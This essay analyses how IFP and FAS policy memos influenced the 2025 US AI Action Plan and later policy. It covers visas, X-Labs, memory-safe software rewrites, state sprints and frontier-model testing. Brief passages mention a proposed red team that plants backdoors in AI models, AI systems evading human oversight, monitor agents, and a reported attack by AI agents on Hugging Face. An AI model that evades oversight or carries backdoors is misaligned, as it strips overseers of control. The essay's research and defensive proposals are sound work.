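The White House made no recommendations on immigration, the biggest subject it left out from the two submissions. IFP pointed out that most researchers in the United States with a PhD in AI were born abroad. Immigrants had founded or co-founded 66% of the top AI start-ups, and 72% of those immigrant founders had first come as students.

IFP addressed its 12 measures to the administration. Several of them concern delays:

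- **Shortage occupations:** the government would add AI jobs to Schedule A, a list of occupations whose shortage it already accepts. Employers hiring for a listed job don't have to prove that they could not find an American.
- **Renewals:** AI researchers and engineers could renew their visas inside the United States instead of travelling abroad to do so.
- **Extraordinary ability:** officials would get objective standards for judging AI specialists who apply for O-1 visas. Holders could plan to stay permanently without endangering the visa, and their spouses could work.
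- **Recruitment:** a new programme would seek out foreign talent, on the model of Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War.

FAS proposed a new visa for founders of AI companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses. Only Congress could create it. FAS suggested that in the meantime the president could publicly support a bill and tell agencies to look for faster routes under existing law.

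The White House addressed the same shortage by training Americans. Its plan includes many measures on apprenticeships, school programmes and retraining. It also directs agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, but doesn't specify where they should come from. More training could eventually reduce the need for some foreign workers, such as electricians at data centres, but it is much less likely to reduce the need for experienced AI researchers within the few years the plan focused on.

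Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead an AI Forge project, according to GovSignals. A scientist on an H-1B work visa may serve as a technical lead, but every foreign participant, even a permanent resident, must file extra paperwork and receive approval before the team can present its proposal. DARPA has security reasons for these restrictions, since the research is for military and intelligence use. But they also reduce the number of people who can lead the interpretability research that FAS and IFP wanted, because most PhD-level researchers in the field were born abroad.

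### What each proposal needed

| Proposal | What it needed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability programme | Research money and a lead agency | Launched, with no winners named |
| Focused research organisations | Large multi-year awards | NSF has opened the first competitions |
| A permanent NAIRR | A law and a regular budget | In use, without the commitment FAS wanted |
| Help with buying AI | GSA staff and negotiated contracts | In use |
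| Enforced DNA screening | A new funding rule and staff to enforce it | No new enforcement found |
| Incident hub | An agency willing to run it | NIST is still preparing |
| IFP's visa measures | Mostly new guidance or rules | Absent from the plan |
| FAS's founder visa | An act of Congress | Absent from the plan |

A proposal's success depended less on its cost than on whether it fit the administration's position and whether an agency wanted to do it and already had a suitable budget. Officials could have met several of IFP's visa requests by rewriting guidance, at almost no expense, but the White House took up none of them. By contrast, NSF is going ahead with X-Labs, which will cost $1.5 billion. DARPA, NSF and GSA each received a task that resembled their normal work.

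DNA screening is harder to explain, because the White House asked for it in plain terms and agencies can attach conditions to their grants without a new law. One likely reason is that somebody has to keep checking what laboratories buy and withhold money from those that break the rule. The plan did not name an agency to do this or offer to pay for it. University researchers also have much more reason to welcome AI Forge and X-Labs, which offer them money, than to press for inspections of their own orders.

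## Memos prepared after the plan, for Congress, the states and later openings

In the months after the AI Action Plan came out, IFP and FAS wrote less about what the government's goals should be and more about how to run a particular project, including its staff, budget and the tests it would have to pass. They also wrote for readers outside the White House, such as members of Congress, state officials and private donors.

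### The Launch Sequence

IFP published most of *The Launch Sequence* (2025) on 11 August 2025, less than three weeks after the plan came out, so its contributors must have started writing before they knew what the plan contained. The collection had 16 proposals by the end of September and gained another in May 2026. Ten of the 17 are about speeding up science and seven are about security.

Several of the security proposals develop ideas from IFP's March 2025 submission. IFP wanted the Defense Department to build a pilot data centre at Security Level 4, and in August it published a proposal for a "sprint" to Level 5, the top of RAND's scale. In March IFP also wanted tools to find hidden backdoors in AI models. The collection proposes that the Defense Department organise one team to plant or exploit such backdoors and another to defend against them.

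IFP acknowledged a common criticism of AI safety proposals, that they rely on "brittle, top-down control" such as licences for large models. It argued that misuse and misalignment could still cause real harm soon, and that safety researchers should build technology that helps defenders even if dangerous abilities spread widely. Most of this work can start without new laws or AI developers' consent. But defences such as safer software and earlier warning of epidemics would do little to stop a developer losing control of its own model.

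IFP also submitted the collection's proposals to the American Science Acceleration Project when it asked for ideas. Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, wanted to use the project to make American science ten times faster by 2030. In January 2026, IFP said it was sending a printed copy of the collection to all 535 congressional offices. Heinrich thanked IFP for coordinating proposals "to help guide" the project, though his thanks did not commit him to any of them.

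### A project to rewrite unsafe software

IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley, is a good example of a project design. Much of the open-source software that businesses and governments depend on is written in the programming languages C and C++. A small mistake in these languages can let a program read or change memory it should not. Attackers use such mistakes to crash the program or run their own code. Bradley attributes about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to these mistakes. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them by checking how a program uses memory before the program runs.

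Engineers once needed several person-years to rewrite even a moderately large C program in Rust. Bradley expected AI to make the rewriting so cheap that human review would become the main cost. He proposed a focused research organisation to rewrite 100 million lines of code before 2030:

1. Staff choose libraries, or shared pieces of code, that many important programs use but few people maintain. Each library also needs enough existing tests to check a new version against.
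2. AI translates the code and improves its structure.
3. Automated tests check that the new version behaves like the old one, and then security and Rust experts review it.
4. Staff help the people who maintain and distribute the software to switch to the new version.

Bradley estimated the cost at $100 million over five years, about 70% of it for specialist staff. DARPA, NSF or a joint programme would pay $50 million to $75 million, with part of the money conditional on reaching milestones. Technology companies would contribute 30% to 40% of the total. The General Services Administration would help change federal purchasing guidelines to favour memory-safe software, giving suppliers a reason to use the new libraries.

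He put the savings at about $2 billion. He assumed that every vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix and that attackers exploit 0.5% of them, at an average cost of $4.8 million each. The average is then $27,000 per vulnerability, so to save $2 billion the project would have to remove about 74,000 memory vulnerabilities, or one for every 1,350 lines. If the code contained only a tenth as many, the project would save about $200 million, still twice its cost, provided that people used the new versions.

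Bradley lists slow adoption among the risks, because operators of critical infrastructure often keep outdated software for fear of breaking something. He also expects attackers to move to other methods, such as tricking employees. One of his examples, the Log4j flaw of 2021, shows the limits of the project, because the flaw let attackers into systems around the world but was in a Java library and was not a memory error. Bradley concedes this and uses the case to show how few volunteers may maintain a vital piece of software.

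Bradley's proposal is much more complete than IFP's March request for a secure pilot data centre. Its main gap is that it names several possible funding agencies without choosing one or citing the law that agency would use. By January 2026, Bradley had grants from IFP and other donors to explore founding a non-profit. IFP's list of results at that point included no federal money for the project.

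### X-Labs at an agency and in a bill

Officials have taken up Caleb Watney's proposal for X-Labs more than any other in the collection. An earlier version, rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, was online by May 2025, before the plan came out, and called for 20 labs by 2026.

In IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, Watney proposed four types of award. The first would fund institutions doing open-ended basic science, and the second would fund teams building a missing tool or dataset. The third would fund organisations that pass the money on to promising early ideas, and the fourth would give new teams small grants for planning. Watney also pointed to "other transaction" authority, which lets some agencies make agreements outside the usual rules for grants and contracts. Agencies with this authority could start without waiting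 for Congress.

NSF used this authority for its own X-Labs. In December 2025, Representatives Josh Harder and Jay Obernolte introduced the *Launching X-Labs for Breakthrough Science Act* (2025), which would create a similar programme at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| | Watney's proposal | NSF programme | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Probably NSF, NIH and the Energy Department | NSF | NIH |
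| Main award per year | $10–50 million | $10–50 million | $5–50 million |
| Length | Seven years | Nine-month trial, then two to three years | Seven years |
| Types of award | Four | One, for teams developing new technology | The same four |
| Renewal | At most 70% of labs | Teams may move to other funding | Once, with a cap that NIH sets |
| Position | Published August 2025 | Five topics announced, no awards listed | Introduced, with no later action by June 2026 |

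The bill is much closer to Watney's design than the NSF programme is. NSF kept his award size and legal route but aims its programme at commercial technology. Watney told the American Institute of Physics (*NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams*) that he would love to see the model used for more basic research. NSF also shortened its awards. In December 2025 it planned for them to last at least four years, but Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’* later gave the length as two to three years after the trial.

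NSF had expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026, but in early December it was still inviting people to a January webinar on its newest topic, the physical limits of computing. The House bill authorises "such sums as may be necessary", so even if Congress passed it, NIH would need a separate decision on money. AIP's *Launching X-Labs for Breakthrough Science Act of 2025* (2025) lists only one action on the bill, its introduction.

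Some scientists fear that X-Labs will take money from basic research. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called the programme a "terrible idea", and Physics World reported that other parts of NSF could lose up to 30% of their budgets. Daniel Correa, who heads FAS, disputes this in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026). He says the money comes from the budget of NSF's technology directorate and amounts to about 2% of NSF's total. Correa is not neutral, since he championed the original proposal for focused research organisations in 2020.

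### From officials to donors

IFP also mentioned, in its January 2026 list of results, a bill then being drafted on automated checks of scientific findings, and a new philanthropic fund to buy drug companies' regulatory documents for training AI. The list included no new federal programme or bill for any of the seven security proposals, although several of their authors were continuing related work at DARPA, RAND and elsewhere.

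The first proposals in IFP's series were mainly for the federal government, but IFP then allowed new ones to rely entirely on donors. Anyone may now send IFP a pitch of 200 to 400 words. If IFP accepts it, the author spends 8 to 14 weeks turning it into a plan of under 2,000 words and receives $10,000 on publication. IFP also helps find funders and someone to lead the project. Tom Kalil, whose advice on writing memos FAS publishes, is one of the advisers.

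Donors can act without a new president or a vote in Congress, so a project no longer has to wait for a policy window. IFP is also more direct about its fears than it was in its March 2025 submission. In the "alignment and control" section of the 2026 call, IFP warns that AI systems can evade human oversight and invites plans for AI agents that monitor other AI models. But a donor cannot require a company to use such a monitor.

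### FAS turns to the states

Between 8 and 11 June 2026, FAS published ten memos in *Source Code* (2026), a policy sprint with the Kapor Foundation on trust and fairness in AI. Their subjects include police reports written by AI, software that sets workers' pay, AI decisions in Medicaid, and agreements between data centre builders and local communities. At least four give a role to state governments. All ten deal with the harm AI does in ordinary use, and none is mainly about severe harm from frontier models.

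In *Source Code*, an essay accompanying the memos, FAS explained that good rules often fail because nobody has prepared the institutions that must apply them. California, for example, required an inventory of high-risk automated systems in state agencies. The first inventory wrongly reported none, because officials had relied largely on agencies' answers to an email survey. In New York, a law required checks for bias in hiring software, but many employers had never collected the demographic data the checks needed. FAS said its memo writers had therefore considered each institution's staff and resources. FAS took the memos to a Senate office building for its *Source Code* event, but there is no public record of a government adopting any of them.

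The Colorado sprint was closer to a traditional transition project, because FAS wanted proposals ready for the new governor due to be elected in November 2026 and for the next legislature. FAS dates the project to March 2026, although it opened the call for ideas in April and chose authors in May. FAS's *Colorado Future Systems Policy Sprint* presents nine memos on jobs, technology and climate, including one on independent monitoring of data centres' environmental effects. It was the Day One Project's first sprint for a single state. FAS worked with states because it expected them to fill gaps left by changes in federal policy.

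In *Establishing the Colorado Applied AI Workforce Initiative*, Hill (2026) designed a training scheme for 1,000 jobseekers, employees of small organisations and local government workers. Each would spend 24 hours learning to build and test a simple AI agent for one task, such as drafting a notice to residents from county policy. The scheme could spend up to $2.8 million, or $2,800 a person, of which no more than $1.5 million could come from a federal workforce fund.

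Hill's most useful addition is a set of rules for when to stop or expand the scheme. The state would pause enrolment if fewer than 150 of the first 200 learners passed. It could expand the scheme only if at least 75% of participants finished and enough of them later used their training at work. A future governor could therefore end a failing pilot without arguing about what counts as failure.

The sprint came too late to influence Colorado's main decision on AI regulation. A working group convened by the outgoing governor had already agreed in March on a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Hill instead addresses a practical problem with a law taking effect in January 2027, which will require organisations to document their automated decision tools but creates no programme to train the staff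 who must do it. Authors from the sprint have spoken to legislators and candidates' staff, but no adoption is on record.

### Fellows and memos on frontier AI

FAS returned to frontier AI with a fellowship that drew more than 3,700 applicants. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* cited Anthropic's Mythos model and the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as reasons the dangers now looked less hypothetical.

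FAS's AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship runs from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027 and pays $5,000. Each fellow writes a policy memo on one AI safety problem, working about five hours a week, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. That is roughly 100 hours, compared with the 10 to 15 that FAS expected of a Day One author in 2024. Fellows also have to promote their idea, and FAS's posting for the fellowship mentions meeting decision-makers and building coalitions. They will present their work in Washington in the week of 22 February, less than two months after the new Congress first meets.

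FAS published two memos on testing frontier models as the fellowship was starting. One, from 9 October, is about the June executive order on early government access to models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set a secret threshold for dangerous cyber abilities and then decides which models exceed it. The government and developers also choose, without public criteria, the "trusted partners" who get early access to those models.

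The memo proposed that research centres working for the Defense Department test the models and that the NSA director keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. FAS estimated that the tests would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and that the centres could start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year. It rejected CAISI for the job because CAISI has a small budget and is not a national security agency.

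The centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. AI companies do not fund them, but the Defense Department does, and the NSA is part of that department. FAS admits that they are "not perfectly insulated". They could still catch technical errors, and their written record would make it harder for the NSA director to ignore a result. But a developer could avoid the process, because participation under the order is voluntary.

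The other memo, from 28 September, proposed a clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. The next day, Trump signed the accord under which AI companies would choose their own auditors. California's laws on AI evaluators and auditors date from 9 September, so the FAS memo cannot have been their source.

### Proposals for the next Congress

Industry began to address the new Congress within days of the November midterms. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported on 5 November that Chamber of Progress, a coalition with funding from technology companies, hoped for more attention to consumer protection once Democrats took the majority in January. The coalition's call for standards may have a different purpose from a safety-minded group's, since national standards could protect the public but could also override state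 AI rules, as many companies want.

Two think tanks outside the safety-minded group have also published agendas. The centrist Third Way's memo "Tech Realism" proposed safety guardrails, consumer protection and help for workers. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Daniel Castro replied that Congress should also help businesses, hospitals and schools adopt AI faster. He wanted more federal money for AI safety research and support for the government's testing centre, but as part of a programme for growth.

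Castro expects a contest between two alliances. One would unite progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to restrain AI companies, perhaps by pausing AI development or banning new data centres. The other would unite members of both parties who want faster adoption with some safeguards. A memo's request for money to test models could appeal to both alliances, but a request for a moratorium would probably depend on the first.

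The two AI safety bills stalled in the Senate. By June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had released a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless the X-Labs bill passes before January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

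## Whether the memos caused the policies

Of the 34 recommendations that IFP and FAS sent to the White House in March 2025, seven appear in full in the AI Action Plan and 14 in part. Officials may have copied these ideas from the two submissions, but they might also have adopted them without reading either one.

### Other ways to explain a match

There are four main alternatives to the explanation that a memo persuaded someone.

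| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials already held the view | They had published it before the memo came out | They had opposed it or shown no interest |
| Industry asked for the same thing | Several large companies made the request | The measure costs companies money |
| The idea was common property | Many unconnected people had proposed it | The policy copies an unusual term, number or design from the memo |
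| The author or an ally joined the government | One of them took a job there before the policy came out | Nobody connected with the memo had a part in the drafting |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same policy, and a memo can still matter in some of them. If an author takes a government job and carries out their own proposal, the idea caused the policy, though the memo may only have helped its author get hired.

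The people who drafted a policy are the best witnesses, because they know which documents they read. But they may credit the comments they received out of politeness, or remember someone else's idea as their own. Shared wording is more objective evidence but rarely settles the question. For example, the plan uses Rodriques and Marblestone's term "focused research organisations", but donors had used it for years by 2025, so an official could have learned it without seeing the Day One memo.

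### The official who held the pen

The White House credited the plan to Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, but Dean Ball, a senior adviser at OSTP, did most of the drafting. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from soon after he left, Ball said he "personally held the pen" for most of the process. When agencies asked for conflicting changes, the person drafting the plan decided between them. OSTP had only 25 to 30 staff by his estimate, compared with about 150 under Biden, so one adviser's views could have a large influence.

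Ball came from outside FAS and IFP. He had been a research fellow at a George Mason University centre, according to the Mercatus Center's *Dean W. Ball*, and a non-resident fellow at another think tank, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball* (2025).

Ball had also written what amounted to a transition memo. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he recalled publishing a list of proposals a week or two after Trump won, and said he would have made the same ones if Kamala Harris had won. People joining the administration contacted him, and he was soon talking to Kratsios, the future head of OSTP.

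Kratsios quickly offered Ball a job, but the hiring took months. MeriTalk reported that Ball started in mid-April 2025. Congress sets OSTP's small budget, so many of its staff formally belong to other agencies, universities or non-profits. Outside organisations can therefore influence the White House by lending it staff as well as by sending it memos.

Ball's list from November 2024, which thezvi summarised that month in the newsletter issue *AI #91*, overlaps heavily with the plan. Ball wanted the AI Safety Institute to stay inside NIST, design tests for major risks together with AI companies, and lend its expertise to other agencies testing models. He also wanted a federal law to override state AI laws, a much narrower version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, faster permits and continued export controls. The plan contains some version of each, although it does less than he wanted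 on state laws and the framework.

Ball's own views are therefore a serious rival explanation for the plan's support of the testing centre. He had published his case for the centre four months before IFP and FAS made theirs to the White House. The plan also gave the centre the job of helping other agencies test AI, which Ball had proposed and neither group had stressed.

But the plan also left out two ideas from Ball, its main drafter. One, from his list, was a law requiring frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies and the behaviour they intend their models to have. The other was private governance of frontier AI, the subject of a paper he wrote before joining OSTP, which the Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads* discusses. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said AI governance was a difficult subject inside the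 administration at the time. He also thought much of it needed legislation, and the plan covered only what the executive branch could do alone. The same limits kept out some proposals from FAS and IFP.

### What Ball took from the submissions

The deadline for comments passed a month before Ball arrived. He said on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, recorded on his last day, that he had a first draft by the end of April or early May (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball 2025). In the Statecraft interview he said that the late April version was about 75% similar to the published plan. He could work this fast because he had done most of the research before he joined the White House.

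This timing makes older memos more plausible influences than the March submissions. Someone who followed AI policy closely in 2024 could easily have come across *Compute in America* or FAS's legislative sprint. Ball had only a few weeks in office to read 10,068 comments before the draft was largely complete. But he had known for months that he might get the job, and some organisations published their submissions in March, so he could have read those before he started.

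Ball advises future officials to arrive with their policy ideas "pretty well baked", because they will have no time to develop any in office. FAS gives the same reason for writing memos early. But if other officials work as Ball did, a memo is most likely to influence them before they join the government, when nobody can be sure who will be appointed.

He did read many of the comments, and he described their usefulness as "heavy-tailed", with some extremely useful. His main example was specific, practical advice on electricity for data centres, which helped him learn the subject. IFP's submission fits that description, but he did not say whose comments he meant. Dairy farmers' groups raised points he would never have considered, but he left agriculture out of the plan because he was not confident enough in any particular measure. He told Frazier and colleagues that OSTP also turned down "a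 lot of great ideas" from the comments to keep the plan short and focused.

Ball called the public's comments "essential" in a note of thanks on the day the White House released the plan. His later, more specific remarks are better evidence, since people tend to be generous in notes of thanks.

Ball's comments on federal land show that at least one of IFP's arguments reached him, though he rejected it. He knew that IFP hoped to use the leases to demand better security, and he named IFP's Tim Fist as the person behind the idea. But he disliked making the federal government a landlord that could later write whatever demands it wanted into a lease. He also worried that people would see the policy as a public sacrifice for distant billionaires, and he did not think a lack of land was holding companies back.

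IFP answered in a note added to the interview. Its staff had argued that the benefit came from having one authority responsible for permits and approvals, not from the land itself. A second note cited the Energy Department's September 2025 request for data centre proposals at Idaho National Laboratory, which required a security plan. The requirement is a small part of the bargain IFP wanted, since a company can submit a plan without meeting any particular standard.

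The interviewer works at IFP. He had played on a trivia team with Ball and, a few weeks after Ball joined OSTP, talked with him about how to be effective. IFP therefore had easier access to the plan's drafter than most of the people who sent in comments. But Ball says he met hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand, while preparing the plan, and IFP did not persuade him on federal land.

### Why the comments are hard to trace

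When an agency writes a regulation, researchers can compare the draft with the final rule to see whether the text moved toward what a commenter requested. The agency's written replies to comments, such as those *DOCKET* assesses, are weaker evidence of influence, because an agency will readily agree with a comment that supports what it already planned to do.

Nobody can make a before-and-after comparison for the AI Action Plan, because OSTP collected comments before Ball had written his draft and never published that draft. Ball thought publishing it could have caused political scandals, alarmed companies or disturbed trade negotiations. He also showed most agencies only the parts that concerned them until the last minute, to reduce leaks and to stop officials commenting on subjects outside their work.

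He had sensible reasons for working this way, but it leaves outsiders heavily dependent on his memory. His accounts of the process in several long interviews broadly agree, but he has little reason to dwell on ideas he borrowed without noticing, and nobody else who worked on the draft has given a comparable account.

After April, agencies had more chance than outside groups to change the text. Ball spent the next two and a half months working out with the agencies what each recommendation should cover. They corrected technical mistakes, argued over whether to include some items, and changed others to fit their staff and funding. A partial match with a memo may therefore mean that an agency weakened a proposal Ball had accepted in full, or that he accepted only part of it.

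### Where a memo may have made a difference

Outside influence is most plausible for interpretability. thezvi's summary of Ball's 2024 list mentions DARPA only for research into technical protocols for AI, similar to those that run the internet. Pathways AI's *AI Strategy for a New American President* guessed that mechanistic interpretability, adversarial robustness and third-party safety tests before release would all become less useful for AI policy under Trump, but the administration's plan recommended research on interpretability and robustness and called for CAISI to test frontier models with their developers.

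This suggests that somebody made a persuasive case, but doesn't show who. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and IFP had both asked for a large interpretability programme in March 2025, but others were interested too. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, an FAS memo that ties the subject to the administration's goals, borrows a comparison between interpretability and an MRI scan from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. DARPA had also run a similar programme in Trump's first term, and one list of proposals is not a full record of what Ball thought. FAS and IFP can fairly claim to have helped, but there is no good way to divide the credit.

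The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball was a fellow until he joined OSTP, is another possible source of the procurement toolbox, besides FAS. The toolbox fits the foundation's goal of faster adoption better than it fits Langevin's guide to the rules. Ball may have discussed the subject with his colleagues there, but none of his public statements show that he took the idea from them.

Industry's wishes are enough to explain most of the measures on data centres. But Carvão and colleagues found few calls for safety from big technology companies other than Anthropic. A think tank therefore has a stronger claim to have influenced a safety measure than a permit reform, even if the White House adopted both.

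The best evidence that a memo caused a policy would be a proposal that officials adopted even though it went against both their own position and industry's. None of the seven full matches is like that. Support for the testing centre comes closest, because Biden's administration had created it, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both wanted to keep it. The April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip went against a powerful company's interests, but members of Congress had also pressed for it. IFP's visa proposals conflicted with the administration's views on immigration, and the plan included none of them. This suggests that memos were more useful for giving willing officials something specific to do than for changing officials' minds.

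Ball suggests that officials rediscovered the ideas behind the 2026 testing policies on their own. He estimated in mid-2026 that agencies had done 30% to 40% of the administration's plan, counting classified work, and he thought civil servants and mid-level appointees were carrying it out well. But cabinet secretaries, he said, do not necessarily read every strategy document, and after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them they began to "reinvent" some of the plan's ideas, such as using CAISI and third-party evaluations. If senior officials had not consulted their own administration's plan, they are unlikely to have consulted a think tank's 2025 submission, though their staff may have done so for them.

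### ARPA-H and the Day One Project's figures

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) makes a much broader claim for the Day One Project, stating that the project and its contributors have "inspired" more than $2.6 billion in federal investment, eight federal initiatives and four executive actions. It does not define "inspired", list the items or explain how it counted them. FAS has an interest in a large number because it uses its own count to invite new authors to submit ideas.

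Saying that a memo caused a policy could mean that officials used the memo as their starting point, or only that a programme resembled a memo that came out earlier. The history of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research, shows the difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Day One Project Contributor Dr. Geoffrey Ling Will Testify Before Congress* says that Ling "first called for" the agency in a Day One memo he wrote with Michael Stebbins.

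The idea is older than that memo. By 2017 the Suzanne Wright Foundation, a pancreatic cancer charity with two employees, was publishing articles that called for a health version of DARPA. It also made short videos, several of which still had fewer than 2,300 views each in 2022. But the foundation had won over Ling, who had founded DARPA's biology office, and Stebbins, who had spent six years at OSTP. The proposal reached Joe Biden's campaign, and he was promoting it by August 2019. Ling and Stebbins later wrote their detailed version for the Day One Project.

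Other accounts support this order of events. The news site STAT, quoted in the hepatitis magazine Hep, reported that Biden first proposed the agency during his 2019 campaign and that Ling, Stebbins and the foundation had long backed the idea. The Milbank Memorial Fund traces the proposal to advocacy groups such as the Suzanne Wright Foundation, and says it reached the presidential agenda "in part" through the Day One Project. The White House's *ARPA-H Concept Paper* (2021) requested $6.5 billion and described the idea as "inspired by" DARPA. ARPA-H was founded in March 2022.

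"In part" is a fair description of the memo's role. It can't have given Biden the idea, since he had already promised the agency as a candidate. But that promise still had to be turned into a working agency, and the memo explained why the country needed one and how it could build on existing research programmes. Ling and Stebbins also knew the government from the inside and could explain the proposal to the people who had to act on it. Their contacts probably mattered more than the memo, although the memo gave those contacts something to pass on.

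ARPA-H also makes the $2.6 billion figure harder to interpret. Biden's request for the agency was more than twice that amount, so FAS can't have counted the whole request. If it counted some of the money Congress later provided, part of its total comes from an idea that reached Biden's campaign before FAS published the memo. FAS could clear this up by publishing the list, with the date of each memo and the name of an official who confirms having used it.

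### Money and independence

Two critics attacked the independence of AI safety groups in September 2026. Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. Four days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticised METR, which evaluates AI models, for its closeness to Anthropic and its work with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. It also compared AI safety experts to researchers who studied online disinformation, whom the foundation considers partisans posing as neutral.

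The concern about donors is reasonable, because a think tank that relies on people with a stake in an AI company might recommend what suits that company, perhaps without anyone asking it to. IFP agreed with Anthropic on government testing and tighter chip controls, and those controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

The company and the think tank would also agree if they were worried about the same dangers. A better test is whether a group proposes things the company has reason to dislike. IFP asked for prizes and cheap hosting for open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's, and wanted companies to meet costly security standards in return for faster permits. FAS asked for legal protection for outside researchers who expose flaws in AI models. These proposals make it harder to argue that either group simply speaks for Anthropic. Donors could still bias a group's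 work more subtly, by affecting which subjects it never writes about. Readers could judge this better if each memo named the donors who paid for it and any stake they have in an AI company.

Federal funding creates a different risk because it gives a group a reason to please officials rather than a company. The Foundation for Freedom Online weakens its case by objecting that METR's chief executive supports open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate.

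Jobs, like donations, can create conflicts of interest. Ball returned to the Foundation for American Innovation in August 2025, and about ten months later announced that he would lead a policy team at OpenAI. He says the team will be separate from the company's lobbyists and that he will keep an independent public voice. The move came too late to be evidence that he wrote the plan to suit OpenAI. But in little more than a year he went from a think tank to the White House, back to the think tank and then to a company that the plan affects, so outside advisers, government and industry are less separate than the word "submission" suggests.

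### Did the think tanks lend the plan credibility?

In July 2025 a coalition that included labour, consumer and civil rights groups rejected the White House's approach altogether and issued a rival statement, the People's AI Action Plan, which objected to letting large technology companies write the rules for AI. On this view, think tanks that contributed to the official plan and praised parts of it helped make a deregulatory document respectable.

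Ball's account gives this criticism some support. He had expected the press to call the plan reckless, but its good reception made it "prestigious within the administration", and in his last two or three weeks many more officials wanted to carry it out. Praise for the sections on interpretability and testing may therefore have helped the rest of the plan, including the proposal to limit funding for states with burdensome AI rules.

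In their defence, FAS published its objections to that proposal, and to two others, within a week of the plan's release. A boycott would probably not have stopped the plan, since Trump had ordered it in his first week and Ball already had most of his ideas. But it might have left the plan with fewer safety measures. The plan's prestige also mattered most for those measures, because the orders Trump signed alongside it left them out and agencies could ignore them. The criticism is more convincing against a group that praised the plan and kept quiet about the parts it considered harmful.

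### Did the memos ask for too little?

Critics can also argue that ready-made memos favour small, agreeable measures over binding rules. For example, one Day One memo listed by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposes a NIST framework to help readers judge whether to trust a text. FAS's proposed early warning system became voluntary between June 2024 and March 2025. There are exceptions, such as a memo on the same list that calls for clear federal prohibitions to protect children.

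The White House's choice of document explains some of this. The plan contains no "shalls", as Ball noted, so it could not have included a proposal for a binding law, however well prepared. The Future of Life Institute asked for a moratorium on AI that could escape human control, and the plan contains nothing like it. States were more willing to write binding rules. California, New York and Illinois have all passed transparency requirements for frontier AI developers, similar to the law Ball had wanted from Congress in 2024.

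But modest proposals were of little use to officials in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models with about 90 minutes' notice, according to Ball. He described a group of about 20 people, most with little background in AI, "improvising an AI governance regime from scratch". He also wished the plan had said more about how to respond without panicking once AI became frightening. A detailed draft of the legal authority CNAS had recommended would have had little chance of getting into the plan in July 2025, but officials could have used it eleven months later.
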